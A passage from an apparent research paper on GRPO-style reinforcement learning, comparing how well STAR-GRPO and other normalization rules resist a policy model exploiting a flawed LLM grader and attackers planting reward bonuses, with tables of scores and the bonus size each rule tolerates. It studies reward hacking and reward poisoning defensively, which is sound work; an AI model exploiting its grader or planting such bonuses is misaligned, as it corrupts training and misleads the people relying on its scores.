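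The second experiment tests the weights better, because both methods trained on the same flawed score. Qwen3-4B learned to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against a list of criteria. In STAR-GRPO, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the anchor score without seeing the criteria. A third model, Claude-Sonnet-4-6, judged the results and took no part in training:

| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
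|---|---|---|
| Score from the training grader | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Credited criteria that the judge rejects | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The training score fell slightly while the independent score rose, which we would expect if the model exploited the grader less. These figures come from a single checkpoint of each run. STAR-GRPO also differs from GRPO in its robust centre, batch-wide scale and bounded advantages, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reliability weights contributed.

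The method assumes that the two scorers do not share a flaw. Tian and colleagues prove that if an attack shifts both scores equally, no test based on their difference does better than guessing. They can also limit the share of clean responses that lose weight by calibrating the threshold on trusted examples. That guarantee requires new clean responses to resemble the trusted ones, but training changes the responses.

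### Accidental errors and planted bonuses

None of the scaling rules uses information about why two scores differ, so each treats an accidental 0.01 and a planted 0.01 alike. An attacker, however, can choose the size of the bonus. A useful comparison is the smallest bonus that makes one response in an otherwise tied group stand out from the other seven by half the gap between right and wrong answers in the spread group:

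| Rule | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| GRPO with ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000015 |
| RoVR-GSPO, single block | 0.001 |
| Skip groups with s below 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Never divide by less than 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Divide by s + 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Batch-level scaling with S = 0.5, or mean-only GRPO | 0.50 |

Mean-only GRPO, batch-level scaling and both floors limit the effect of a planted difference only if it is small. An attacker who can add a full point, as in the published attacks on pass-or-fail scores, overcomes all of them. RoVR-GSPO limits only extreme scores, and even then the planted response can keep the largest advantage in its group.

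Several fixes from earlier sections help only with accidental errors or with one source of ties. S-GRPO and the correction for known flip rates assume that errors fall on responses at random, but errors from a planted preference do not. The filter on all-fail groups does not remove a bonus in groups where all eight answers are right. Using win rates, or normalizing rewards separately and weighting them equally, can magnify a consistent preference.

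STAR-GRPO is the only method here that could suppress a large planted bonus, and it needs an anchor that the attacker has not corrupted. With the settings from the medical experiment, a response keeps full reliability until its training score exceeds its anchor score by about 0.16. A bonus of 0.5 that is missing from the anchor score would cut the reliability to about 0.001. A bonus of 0.01 would be too small to reduce the reliability, and only the batch-wide scale would keep its effect small.
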